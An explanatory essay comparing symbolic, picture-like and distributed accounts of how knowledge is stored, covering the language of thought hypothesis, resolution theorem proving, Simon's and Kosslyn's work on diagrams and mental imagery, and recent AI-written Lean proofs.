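# Symbolic and subsymbolic representation: whether either explains how knowledge is stored

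## What counts as a symbol, a picture and a subsymbolic pattern

Symbolic and subsymbolic representation are the two main accounts, in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, of how a mind or machine stores knowledge. In the symbolic account, knowledge consists of discrete tokens that combine by rule into sentence-like structures. In the subsymbolic account, it consists of states below the level of whole symbols. These states may be picture-like, arranged like the things they represent, or they may be patterns of activity over many simple units. The symbolic account grew out of logic and the digital computer, while the subsymbolic account came largely from research on the senses.

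Symbolic and subsymbolic research programmes are about equally old. Both were represented at a symposium on information theory on 11 September 1956, according to Eliasmith and Bechtel's *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (2003). The psychologist George Miller later chose that event as the birth of cognitive science. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that proved theorems of logic. Nathaniel Rochester and three colleagues described a computer model of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that, in Donald Hebb's theory, come to fire together through learning. An everyday puzzle lies behind both talks. Someone who saw a cup on a table this morning can report it in the evening, picture the scene, and infer that the cup would fall if the table tipped. Something in that person lasted through the day, and the dispute is about what form it took.

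### Representation, content and format

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives tree rings as an example of something that fails the second condition. An onlooker can tell a tree's age by counting the rings on its stump, but nothing in the tree uses the rings as a record of its age, so they represent nothing to the tree. On the view Martínez describes, a representation sits between a producer that creates it and a consumer that uses it. Finding a brain state that varies with some object is therefore only part of the evidence. One also needs to find a process whose behaviour depends on that state.

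A representation's content is what it stands for, and its format is the form in which it does so. The numerals XIV and 14 have the same content in different formats. Format determines which operations are easy, which is why long multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The neuroscientist David Marr placed questions about format on the middle of three levels of description. In the computer scientist Ashok Goel's summary, the top level concerns the task and how knowledge breaks it into subtasks, the middle level concerns representations and algorithms, and the bottom level concerns the hardware. Two systems can agree at the top level, knowing the same things about the same cup, but differ in format. They can also share a format while one runs on neurons and the other on silicon.

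### One fact in three formats

In 1978 the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, in *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, compared two ways of representing a ball on a box. The same exercise works for a cup standing on a table. In logical notation the fact is:

ON(CUP, TABLE)

A symbol is a discrete token whose shape is arbitrary with respect to what it stands for, and which a system can recombine with other tokens by rule. If a system uses the symbol CUP for a cup, it can still draw the same inferences when CUP is replaced with X17 throughout. The material is arbitrary too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* points out that the same sentence can exist on paper, in stone or in the settings of switches.

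Together the three symbols express a proposition, a structured claim that can be true or false and doesn't depend on the words of any one language. The German sentence "Die Tasse steht auf dem Tisch" expresses the same proposition. According to Kosslyn, a propositional representation must have a relation (here ON), at least one argument (here the cup and the table), rules of formation, and a truth value. The rules of formation exclude fragments such as ON(CUP). Order also matters, since ON(TABLE, CUP) means that the table is on the cup. Marking which element fills which position is called binding.

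Here is the cup on the table again, as a grid of filled and empty cells:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . . # # . . . .
. . . # # . . . .
# # # # # # # # #
. # . . . . . # .
. # . . . . . # .
```

The grid is a depictive, or picture-like, representation, meaning that its parts stand for parts of the object and the distances between them reflect distances in the object. Unlike the formula, it shows that the cup is about as tall as it is wide and stands slightly left of centre. But no cell stands for "on". In Kosslyn's account, a relation emerges in an image only when the things it relates appear together. The picture also can't be divided as neatly as the formula. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, observe that removing the word "red" from "a red dog" leaves the rest intact, whereas the part of a picture that shows the red also shows the shape of the dog.

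Kosslyn also denies that an image has a truth value of its own. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a picture of a man walking up a hill could equally be a picture of a man sliding down it backwards, so some process has to determine what the picture represents. Negation is hard to depict for the same reason, since a drawing of a bare table could mean that there is no cup on it, no vase or no cat.

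Kosslyn models the picture-like medium as an array in a computer's memory. The cells can lie anywhere in the hardware, provided that the procedures that retrieve them treat certain cells as neighbours, so a picture-like representation does not require a little screen in the head.

The last format needs a network of simple units, each more or less active at a given moment. The obvious scheme would assign one unit to each thing, and Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, by contrast, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Suppose that a network of eight units represents four scenes like this, with 1 for an active unit (the numbers are invented):

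| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup on a shelf | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Glass on a tray | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog under a tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No unit stands for the cup. Unit 1 is also active for the glass, and unit 3 for the dog. The patterns for the two cup scenes match on six of eight units, but neither pattern looks like a cup. The first row also offers no obvious way to find the cup or to tell that it is on top. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by giving each role its own group of units. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, one group has the pattern for whoever does the liking and another has the pattern for what they like.

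### Logic, computers and the language of thought

Symbol strings came into the study of the mind from formal logic. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, trace them to Gottlob Frege and to Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, whose systems derive one expression from another by rules that depend only on form. For example, one may derive "q or p" from p, whatever p and q mean. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an abstract machine that applies rules of this kind to symbols on a tape, with each step depending on the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. The idea influenced John von Neumann's design for the digital computer, which keeps both programs and data in memory. Newell and Simon's theorem prover ran on such a computer, and work of this sort later led them to the physical symbol system hypothesis, that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient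 for general intelligence.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the same idea to human thought in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking operates on sentence-like inner expressions with a grammar. Medieval philosophers, above all William of Ockham, held similar views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into two core claims. First, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner expression that means it, and thinking is a causal sequence of such expressions. Second, the expressions are compositional, so the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Most defenders add that some of these expressions have logical structure, with counterparts of "and", "not" and "if".

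Much of the appeal came from a possible solution to an old problem about rationality. Brains are physical, and physical causes do not respond to meanings as such, yet people's thoughts mostly follow one another in ways that make sense. A possible explanation came from logic. Someone who believes "every cup is breakable" and "this is a cup" concludes "this is breakable". A machine can draw the same conclusion by matching the shapes of the expressions, and if its rules are well chosen, true premises will lead to true conclusions. Critics reply that meaning then plays no causal role, since the shapes alone drive the process. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers regard Fodor's answer to these critics as problematic.

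Two further arguments concern the range of thoughts a person can have. The first is that people can in principle think endlessly many new thoughts with a finite stock of concepts, which a grammar with repeatable rules would allow. But this is true only in principle, because nobody has ever had more than a finite number of thoughts. The second, the argument from systematicity, avoids this problem. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and a system that builds both thoughts from the same parts would explain why. Porot and Mandelbaum concede that the evidence here comes largely from language and introspection, so we can conclude little from it about infants and animals.

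They also describe the current form of the hypothesis as a cluster of six properties that tend to occur together and that researchers can test for separately. Inner expressions have discrete parts. A part keeps its identity when its role changes, so the same part represents Abdel whether he calls someone or is called. Predicates apply to arguments. There are logical operators. Inferences run automatically on the form of the expressions. The system can also represent abstract things, such as justice, that have no characteristic look.

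The language of thought hypothesis does not require every representation to be a sentence, and Fodor allowed for mental images alongside the inner language. The hypothesis is strongest against the view that thought could consist entirely of images or maps. For example, the thought "if the cup is not on the table, then either it is in the sink or somebody has broken it" contains a negation and a disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps.

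### Visual maps, the perceptron and two senses of "subsymbolic"

The other tradition began with studies of what neurons respond to. A neuron in the visual system has a receptive field, the patch of the retina where light changes its firing. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found cells that responded best to edges or bars at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells tend to have neighbouring receptive fields, so this part of the cortex forms a stretched but orderly map of the retina, which suggests a picture-like format. The cells' responses also suggest a distributed format, because a cell that responds to upright edges will fire for a cup, a door frame and a tree, and only the pattern across many cells distinguishes them.

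Both ideas went into the perceptron, the learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the 1950s. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) first describes a version in which light falls on a grid of sensory points. These feed a "projection area", where each unit takes its inputs mostly from one neighbourhood of the grid, much like a receptive field. The connections from there to the next layer, the association area, are random, as are those from the association area to the units that give the response. Learning strengthens the output of the active association units. Rosenblatt thought that the brain was organised in a similar way. In another account of the machine, he wrote that the connections from the retina provide "a sort of map of the visual field", but that beyond it they seem increasingly random. In his view, the map no longer existed in the association areas, where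 he located most learning and memory.

Marr's theory of vision combines features of pictures and symbols. In *Vision* (1982), the first stage is a "primal sketch" of the edges, bars and blobs in an image, and a later stage records how far away each visible surface is and which way it faces. Both keep the spatial layout of the scene. But the primal sketch consists of discrete tokens with attributes such as orientation and length, and Marr regarded it as symbolic.

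This shared ancestry helps explain why writers often treat "pictorial" and "subsymbolic" as one thing. Eliasmith and Bechtel, for example, cite Kosslyn's work on imagery as one of the problems for the symbolic approach, then recommend subsymbolic models as well suited to that kind of perceptual processing. Neither format needs discrete, arbitrary tokens, and both tend to give similar things similar representations. They differ in whether position matters. Renumbering the eight units in the table above, while keeping their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because nothing in it depends on which units are next to each other. A process that scans the grid, however, moves from each cell to its neighbour, so the pictorial format does depend on which cells are adjacent.

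"Subsymbolic" also has a narrower sense that excludes pictures. Following the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, Eliasmith and Bechtel use it for models whose individual units are too small to have their own meaning, so that only patterns over many units can be interpreted. In the wider sense, the word covers both picture-like and distributed states. Equating symbolic with digital and subsymbolic with analogue is a common mistake. Eliasmith and Bechtel point out that nearly all subsymbolic models run on digital numbers. Kosslyn held that mental images vary continuously, but the array he offers as a model of their medium has a finite number of cells.

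A distributed pattern can be a symbol. Touretzky and Hinton built a network that ran classical if-then rules, with each symbol spread over many units and each unit shared among many symbols. Hinton and colleagues preferred to see distributed representations as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, and warned against treating them as a rival. But they added that the symbolic description may capture only the coarse features of what the network does, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

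### The active state and the store

A person can know where the cup is without thinking about it. The active state is the pattern present during the thought, and the store is what persists when the person is not thinking it. On an ordinary computer the two usually share a format, since opening a file copies it from the disk into working memory. Rosenblatt held that the brain, by contrast, keeps no images at all and that what remains of an experience is a change in the connections. Most theorists of his day assumed that the brain kept coded copies of what it had sensed, so that someone who knew the code could reconstruct the original from the trace, as one develops a photographic negative.

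A network's weights are the adjustable strengths of these connections. Smolensky (1988) says they play the role that the program plays in a conventional computer. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presents a model in which the trace of an event is a change in the weights, and the traces of different events are superimposed.

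Suppose, for example, that the units of the eight-unit network feed a ninth, which signals that something might spill. All the weights start at zero, and each lesson adds 1 to the weight from every active unit. This rule is close to the simplest one Rosenblatt considered. After one lesson with the cup on the table, the ninth unit receives a total of 4 when the network is shown that scene again, 3 for the cup on the shelf and 1 for the dog. The lesson already carries over to the cup on the shelf because the two cup scenes share three active units.

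After a second lesson, with the glass on the tray, the eight weights are 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0. Both scenes from the lessons now send 6, but so does the cup on the shelf, on which the network has had no lesson. Nor could anyone work out the lessons from the weights. Even if we know that every scene activates four units, three different pairs of scenes fit these numbers, and one of those pairs includes the cup on the shelf. Real networks have far more units and make much smaller changes, which makes such mix-ups less of a problem, but the same principle applies. Hinton and colleagues write that patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere"; the network re-creates them. They conclude that there is no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction, and think that human memory is like this too.

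The store and the active state can differ so much that a theory can be right about one and leave the other open. Kosslyn, for example, describes images as spatial representations in active memory that the mind generates from "more abstract representations" in long-term memory. If he is right, people who inspect an image of the cup are using something picture-like at that moment, but they need not have kept a picture of it overnight.

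Fodor's thesis has a similar limit. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though few have ever considered the matter, and it is hard to believe that a sentence saying so was already stored in their heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered by restricting the claim to beliefs that play a causal part in an episode of thought. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis mainly about thinking, and weaker as an account of how knowledge is stored.

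### Five questions for any case

Rosenblatt opened his paper with three questions: how an organism senses information, in what form it stores the information, and how the stored information influences recognition and behaviour. A slightly longer list helps to compare cases as different as a theorem prover and a rat:

1. What does the system store?
2. In what format does it store it?
3. What process reads it?
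4. How did it get there?
5. Which behaviour does this explain?

The third question matters because a format has no effect unless a process uses it. Rosenblatt noted that a theory of stored copies also needs a process that compares them with sensory input, whereas changed connections act on the next stimulus directly. The fourth question separates what a system learned from what its designer or evolution built in.

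An anecdote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why answering the fifth question does not answer the first. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program explicitly represented board positions, and its procedures worked on them, but it contained no expression meaning that the queen should come out early. The tendency came from everything else the program did. Dennett took this as a warning against looking for a stored sentence behind every belief we can usefully ascribe. Defenders of the language of thought reply that a system must explicitly represent a rule only if it consults that rule, and this program never did.

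## Facts stored as sentences in a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that stores sentences of logic and derives new ones from them. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon presented in 1956, started from the axioms in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. In "Programs with Common Sense" (1959), John McCarthy proposed doing the same with everyday knowledge. His program, the advice taker, would store sentences such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), along with rules about walking and driving. If its user wanted to get to the airport, it would derive do(go(desk, car, walking)), meaning that the first step is to walk from the desk to the car. McCarthy expected that people could improve such a program just by telling it things, because every rule could use a new sentence immediately.

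### A proof by resolution

Early theorem provers wasted much of their effort, which the logician J. A. Robinson attributed to rules of inference that were too simple and produced far too many combinations (Bembenek, 2016, *The Birth of Prolog*). In 1965 Robinson replaced these rules with a single one, resolution. It takes two sentences, each a list of alternatives joined by "or", finds a claim that appears in one and is negated in the other, removes it, and combines what remains. From "the cup is on the table or in the sink" and "the cup is not on the table", it yields "the cup is in the sink". To prove a conclusion, the program temporarily adds the conclusion's negation to its stored sentences and looks for a contradiction.

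Suppose the program has stored the facts that the cup is on the table and that the table is tipping, and someone asks whether the cup will fall.

| Line | Sentence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ON(CUP, TABLE) | stored |
| 2 | TIPS(TABLE) | stored |
| 3 | not ON(x, y) or not TIPS(y) or FALLS(x) | stored |
| 4 | not FALLS(CUP) | denial of the conclusion, added for this proof |
| 5 | not ON(CUP, y) or not TIPS(y) | derived from 3 and 4, with CUP for x |
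| 6 | not TIPS(TABLE) | derived from 1 and 5, with TABLE for y |
| 7 | contradiction | derived from 2 and 6 |

Line 3 is the rule that if one thing is on another and the lower one tips, the upper one falls. The letters x and y stand for anything, and the program finds what to substitute for them by matching the shapes of the expressions. Since line 4 led to a contradiction, the cup will fall. The program needs to keep only the first three lines after the proof. The sentence FALLS(CUP) was not in the store beforehand, but the program can now add it.

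Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, used a resolution prover in this way to answer questions, and extended the method so that a proof also constructs an answer. If someone asks what will fall, the program searches for a proof that some x will fall and reports the value it found for x.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon thought they had learned something about intelligence in general from programs like these. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions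 designate processes, which the system can carry out as a computer runs a stored program.

They also require expressions to be stable, which means that each one stays in the system until some process explicitly changes or deletes it. When a theorem prover is given a fact about a glass on a tray, it adds a line and leaves ON(CUP, TABLE) as it was, whereas in the eight-unit network of the previous section, the second lesson altered weights that the first had set.

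According to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that one can organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence, and "necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. People are generally intelligent, so the hypothesis implies that human minds work on stored expressions. This is stronger than the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, which someone could accept while denying that the brain contains symbols. Newell and Simon treated the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, like the germ theory of disease, and said that it could be false.

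The hypothesis allows expressions that don't look like sentences of logic. Simon thought that mental pictures were symbol structures too, and he used a small geometry problem to explain why a system might need more than one kind of symbol structure.

### Two lines that may cross

*On the Forms of Mental Representation* (Simon, 1978) describes a rectangle ABCD that is twice as long as it is high. E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of CD. The problem is to determine whether the line EF crosses the diagonal AC inside the rectangle.

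A theorem prover could store the description as sentences, together with axioms of plane geometry, and prove that the lines cross. It would have to show that A and C lie on opposite sides of EF and that the diagonal never leaves the rectangle. The proof depends on the lines being straight, because a curved path from A to C could leave the rectangle and go around EF.

The same system could store coordinates instead. With D at (0, 0) and a height of 1, A is at (0, 1), C at (2, 0), E at (1, 1) and F at (1, 0). The line EF is x = 1, and the diagonal is y = 1 − x/2. Solving the two equations gives (1, ½), which is inside the rectangle.

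Or someone could draw it:

```
A-------E-------B
|  \    |       |
|    \  |       |
|       G       |
|       |  \    |
|       |    \  |
D-------F-------C
```

Anyone looking at the drawing sees the crossing, G, immediately, although the description didn't mention it.

Simon calls these three representations informationally equivalent, because each can be constructed from the others without losing anything. They are not computationally equivalent, because the same conclusions take more work to reach in some than in others. Most people find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest. He explains the difference by defining a representation as a way of organising data together with the basic operations that work on it quickly. In a list, the basic operation is finding the next item, while in an array it is looking up the item at given coordinates. People can quickly notice where two drawn lines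 meet, but they have no fast operation for applying axioms about the sides of a line.

In arithmetic, we can count the steps each format requires. Pineda, Lee and Garza, in *Abstraction, Visualisation and Graphical Proof*, compare a simple machine that adds numbers written as rows of strokes with one that adds decimal numbers in columns. The first machine's work grows in proportion to the numbers, while the second's grows only with their logarithm, which is roughly the number of digits. To add 1,238 and 2,416, the first must process thousands of strokes and the second only four columns. The decimal format saves steps but requires a machine with a more complicated procedure, which has a little over 110 internal states.

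Simon also used the rectangle to ask what people store. He suspected that human memory is basically a network of labelled associations, in which one can follow a link such as "father of" from John to another person. Such a network could easily hold the finished picture, including G, but he doubted that people could use it to discover G. He thought they might need a "mind's eye", something like a fine grid, to do that. In informal tests, he had people picture the rectangle without seeing it and add the line BF, which crosses the diagonal at a point H. Most could tell that H is closer to J, the midpoint of BF, than to F, but fewer than half could also tell that HF is twice as long as JH. Simon concluded that a mental picture holds little information, so an associative memory could store it.

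### Fregean and analogical representation

Simon's drawing is what the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1971), in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, calls an analogical representation, one in which the properties and relations of the parts represent properties and relations of the parts of the thing represented. The category is wider than the picture-like format, since the relations need not be distances. In a perspective drawing, for example, "higher on the page" can mean "further away".

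Sloman calls the other kind Fregean, after Frege. A Fregean expression applies function signs to arguments, as in "the brother of (the wife of (Tom))". Its structure matches the steps for finding the man, which start with Tom, then go to his wife and then to her brother. It doesn't represent the structure of the man himself. This is why one Fregean language can cover politics, music and chemistry, while no single kind of map could cover all three. But a program that uses such a language needs extra methods to search efficiently in each subject.

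Sloman argued that inferences made with diagrams can be valid, though many logicians regarded diagrams as mere aids to finding the real proof. For example, if circle A lies inside circle B, and circle C lies entirely outside B, then A and C cannot overlap. He counts this inference as valid because any three classes that fit the first two facts must also fit the third.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, from around 1960, used diagrams only to help decide what to try to prove. It stored each problem both as symbols and as a figure. According to Simon, before the program tried to prove that two angles were equal, it measured them on the figure, and it attempted a proof only if they were roughly equal. Unequal angles in an accurate figure show that the conjecture is false, but equal angles still need a proof because they may be equal only in that figure.

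Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, measured how much searching a diagram can save. In their problem, two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. The answer, five times as heavy, takes seven inferences in either format. A model that works from a plain list of facts examines 138 items along the way. The last step alone takes 31, because the model has to check that no other rope supports the weight. In the diagrammatic version, each fact carries a location, and the model retrieves everything at one location together, so it moves from rope to pulley to rope with almost no searching.

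Both versions consist of symbols, however. The "diagram" is a set of expressions indexed by place, so the saving comes from how the model organises its facts. The figure of 138 also assumes a list without an index. Larkin and Simon say that drawing also helps by making information explicit. A line across two parallels creates eight angles that the verbal description may never mention, and a person sees them without constructing them one by one. Larkin and Simon add that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it, which could explain why physics students often refuse to draw one.

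### What stored sentences explain, and what they leave out

Stored sentences explain how knowledge recombines. Line 3 of the proof applies to a cup, a vase or a cat, even though nobody wrote it with cups in mind, and the same symbols can be rearranged to form other thoughts. Stored sentences also explain exact inference, since a thousand correct steps preserve truth as well as three do.

Some evidence suggests that people, too, store what they read in a form independent of the words. In an experiment that Simon reports, bilingual people read some sentences in English and others in French. Later they often mistook a translation of a sentence for the one they had read. In another version, participants confused sentences with simple drawings. These results count against the idea that people store strings of words. They fit the idea that people store propositions, but they would also fit any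 other format that both languages and drawings share. Participants also sometimes remembered the original wording.

Choosing the right sentences is harder than storing them. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed exchange that followed McCarthy's talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few it needed as premises. He doubted that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy replied that his example was meant to isolate the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved. He also pointed out that nobody stores a separate sentence for every pair of places one can drive between. A hundred places would require thousands of sentences, so a sensible system stores a general rule and derives the rest. This is a good argument for storing rules, but it doesn't explain how a machine would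 find the relevant facts.

A related difficulty is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Lindsay, in *Qualitative Geometric Reasoning*, describes it as the problem of updating knowledge when some facts change. If someone carries the table into the garden, a rule can state where the table is now, but it doesn't follow logically that the cup is still white or the cat still asleep. One could add a sentence for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 500 properties could require 50,000 sentences. Some would also need exceptions, since the cup has gone into the garden with the table.

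Logicians have reduced the number of sentences considerably. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution lists, for each property, every action that can change it, and treats the property as unchanged after any other action. But someone has to know the complete list, and indirect effects like the cup's movement complicate it.

Lindsay's remedy is to use representations with built-in spatial constraints, which update many relations without a separate deduction for each. Sloman had made a similar point about maps. Moving one dot changes a town's distance from every other town, whereas a written description would need many corrections. *Diagrams about Thoughts about Thoughts about Diagrams* goes too far in claiming that diagrams have no frame problem because the consequences of an action are visible in them. If a program shifts the table in the grid of the previous section, the cup stays where it was, with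 nothing under it, unless the program also knows that a moving table carries the cup with it.

Finally, someone has to supply the symbols and rules. A person chose ON, TIPS and FALLS for the proof above, and wrote a rule that is false of a cup glued to the table. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, employed people for decades to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Defenders can reply that this is a problem of acquiring knowledge, and that a program might learn sentences and then store them. This reply is more convincing for facts, which people also learn by being told, than for the basic vocabulary. It also doesn't explain how the symbols get their meaning.

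### Proofs that neural networks write

By 2026, neural networks could write the sentences themselves, at least in mathematics. In August, agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote it in Lean, a language that makes every step of a proof explicit so that a program can check it. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* that the work took 11 days and 13 million lines, and that the proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic also says that people set occasional priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. The agents followed a known human proof and built on libraries that mathematicians had already written.

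Neural networks have also written formal proofs of new results. In September, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and Lean checked the proof.

The networks choose which premises to use and what to prove next, which is the part that troubled Bar-Hillel. The symbolic checker then checks the proof, a task theorem provers always did well. Its guarantee depends on the program that reads the sentences working correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Anthropic had also run its proof through two external checkers, one of which confirmed that the theorem proved was the one mathematicians mean.

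During the Fermat project, knowledge was stored in at least two places, the agents' networks and an external record of mathematical statements. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built around a shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. This suggests that storing exact sentences outside a network helps it with long tasks, but the platform also sped up checking and made earlier results easier to find, so the tree may not fully explain the success.

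The agents also drew on mathematics they had learned in training, and this store was less exact. On the eighth day, one of them recalled that a certain quantity was 1, noticed that this didn't fit a known formula, and worked out that it was 2. The Lean files show the format of the finished proof, but not the format in which the network stored what it recalled. Similarly, if a mathematician writes a proof in Lean, we have little reason to think that her brain stores lines of Lean.

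## Mental rotation and the scanning of imagined maps

Psychologists can't read a person's mental representations the way an engineer can read the sentences in a theorem prover's files, so they have tried to infer the format of those representations from how long people take to use them. The method relies on the point Simon made with his rectangle, that two formats can hold the same information but make different operations fast. In two experiments on mental imagery in the 1970s, people's response times were like those of someone turning a real object or looking across a real map. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people think with something like pictures. Others thought the results were weak evidence about format, and the argument was still going in the 2000s.

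### Turning a figure in the mind

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed a solid object made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object in different orientations. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". They couldn't answer by comparing simple features, because an object and its mirror image have the same number of cubes and bends.

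The two drawings differed in orientation by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. When both showed the same object, the average response time rose almost linearly, from about one second at 0° to a little over four seconds at 180°, or roughly one extra second for every 60°. Participants said they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

The times rose about as steeply for rotations in depth as for rotations in the plane of the page. Rotating a drawing in the plane leaves its lines unchanged relative to one another, but rotating the object in depth changes the lengths of the lines and hides some faces of the cubes. So if the participants were rotating anything, it was a three-dimensional object and not a flat copy of the drawing.

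### Scanning an island

In Kosslyn's first scanning experiment, in 1973, people took longer to "see" a part of an imagined object when it was further from where they had started. But the longer routes also passed more parts, a flaw that Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) acknowledge. A network of propositions could produce the same result if each part in between added a link to follow.

Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser (1978) removed the flaw with a map of an invented island. The map contained seven objects, such as a hut, a tree and a rock, placed so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. Participants learned to draw the map from memory. They then pictured it, focused on an object that the experimenter named, and heard a second word. If the word named something on the map, they were to scan to it and press a button when they got there; otherwise,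 they pressed another button. The further apart the two objects were, the longer people took, and the correlation between distance and time was 0.97.

A control group also pictured the map and focused on the first object, but they only had to decide whether the second object was on the island and did not have to consult the image. Distance made no difference for this group. Kosslyn's team concluded that the distance effect came from the image itself and not from an underlying list of the island's contents.

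In another experiment, people studied a schematic face. Once it was out of sight, the experimenters asked them to picture it at one of three sizes. People took longer to scan from the mouth to the eyes when the imagined face was larger. This effect can't come from how closely they had linked the mouth and the eyes when they learned the face, because the experimenters chose the size afterward.

One would expect these times from a picture-like format. A picture of the island preserves the distance between two parts, so a process that moves from each cell to its neighbour has to cross that distance, but in a list of facts, the line about the tree may come directly after the line about the hut even if the tree and the hut are far apart. Similarly, a picture of an object's shape has to show it at some orientation, so anyone who compares two shapes by laying one over the other has to turn one of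 them first.

Kosslyn's work on imagined cats suggests that people who form an image do something different from people who don't. Claws are smaller than a head, but people associate them more strongly with cats. People were faster to confirm the claws when simply asked whether cats have these parts, but faster to confirm the head when asked to find the parts on a mental image of a cat. If imagining a cat only meant consulting a list of its properties, people should have been faster with the same part both times.

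### Kosslyn and Shwartz's program

Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz turned the theory into a computer program. It holds the image in an array called the "surface matrix", which has limited resolution, is sharpest in the middle, and loses its contents unless the program keeps refreshing them.

The program draws objects in the array using two kinds of long-term files. One kind records what an object looks like as a list of points, each given by its distance from a centre, r, and its angle, θ. This makes resizing and rotating easy. The program doubles every r to draw the object twice as large, and adds 45° to every θ to draw it tilted by 45°. The other kind contains facts in propositional form, such as which parts an object has and where they go.

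To form an image of a chair, the program first prints the chair's outline in the array. It then looks up the chair's parts, which include a cushion that lies flush on the seat. A procedure called FIND searches the array for the pattern of points that makes up a seat. Another, called PUT, calculates how large the cushion must be to fit, and the program prints it there. If the image is too small for FIND to detect the seat, the program leaves the cushion out. This would explain why people form small images faster but find it harder to see details in them.

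The program scans an image by shifting all the points across the array until the target reaches the sharp centre, and rotates it by moving the points around a pivot. It does both in small steps, so longer movements take more time.

But the array doesn't force the program to move an image in small steps. The program could also erase the image and print a new one at the right angle, which Kosslyn and colleagues call a "blink", in a time that doesn't depend on the size of the turn. They give practical reasons for using small steps, such as being able to check after each one whether the image has turned far enough. When they asked people to scan in both ways, shifting the image gradually was faster over short distances and blinking was faster over long ones.

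The program stores only the numbers and propositions from which it builds a picture. An experiment with letters suggests that people also build images partly from descriptions. Participants saw a grid of 18 letters. Once it was gone, the experimenter called it either "six columns of three" or "three rows of six". People who heard "six columns" later took longer to form the image, although everyone had seen the same grid.

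### Images that are already interpreted

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the picture theory in 1973, and *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) reviews his case. Unlike a photograph, which someone has to interpret, a mental image seems to come already interpreted. People can recall their living room directly, without searching through pictures until they recognise it. If they forget something, they lose a meaningful part, such as a lamp, rather than an arbitrary corner containing half a lamp and half a chair. They may also remember which objects were in a room but not where they stood, whereas a blurred photograph would tend to preserve the layout better than the objects' identities.

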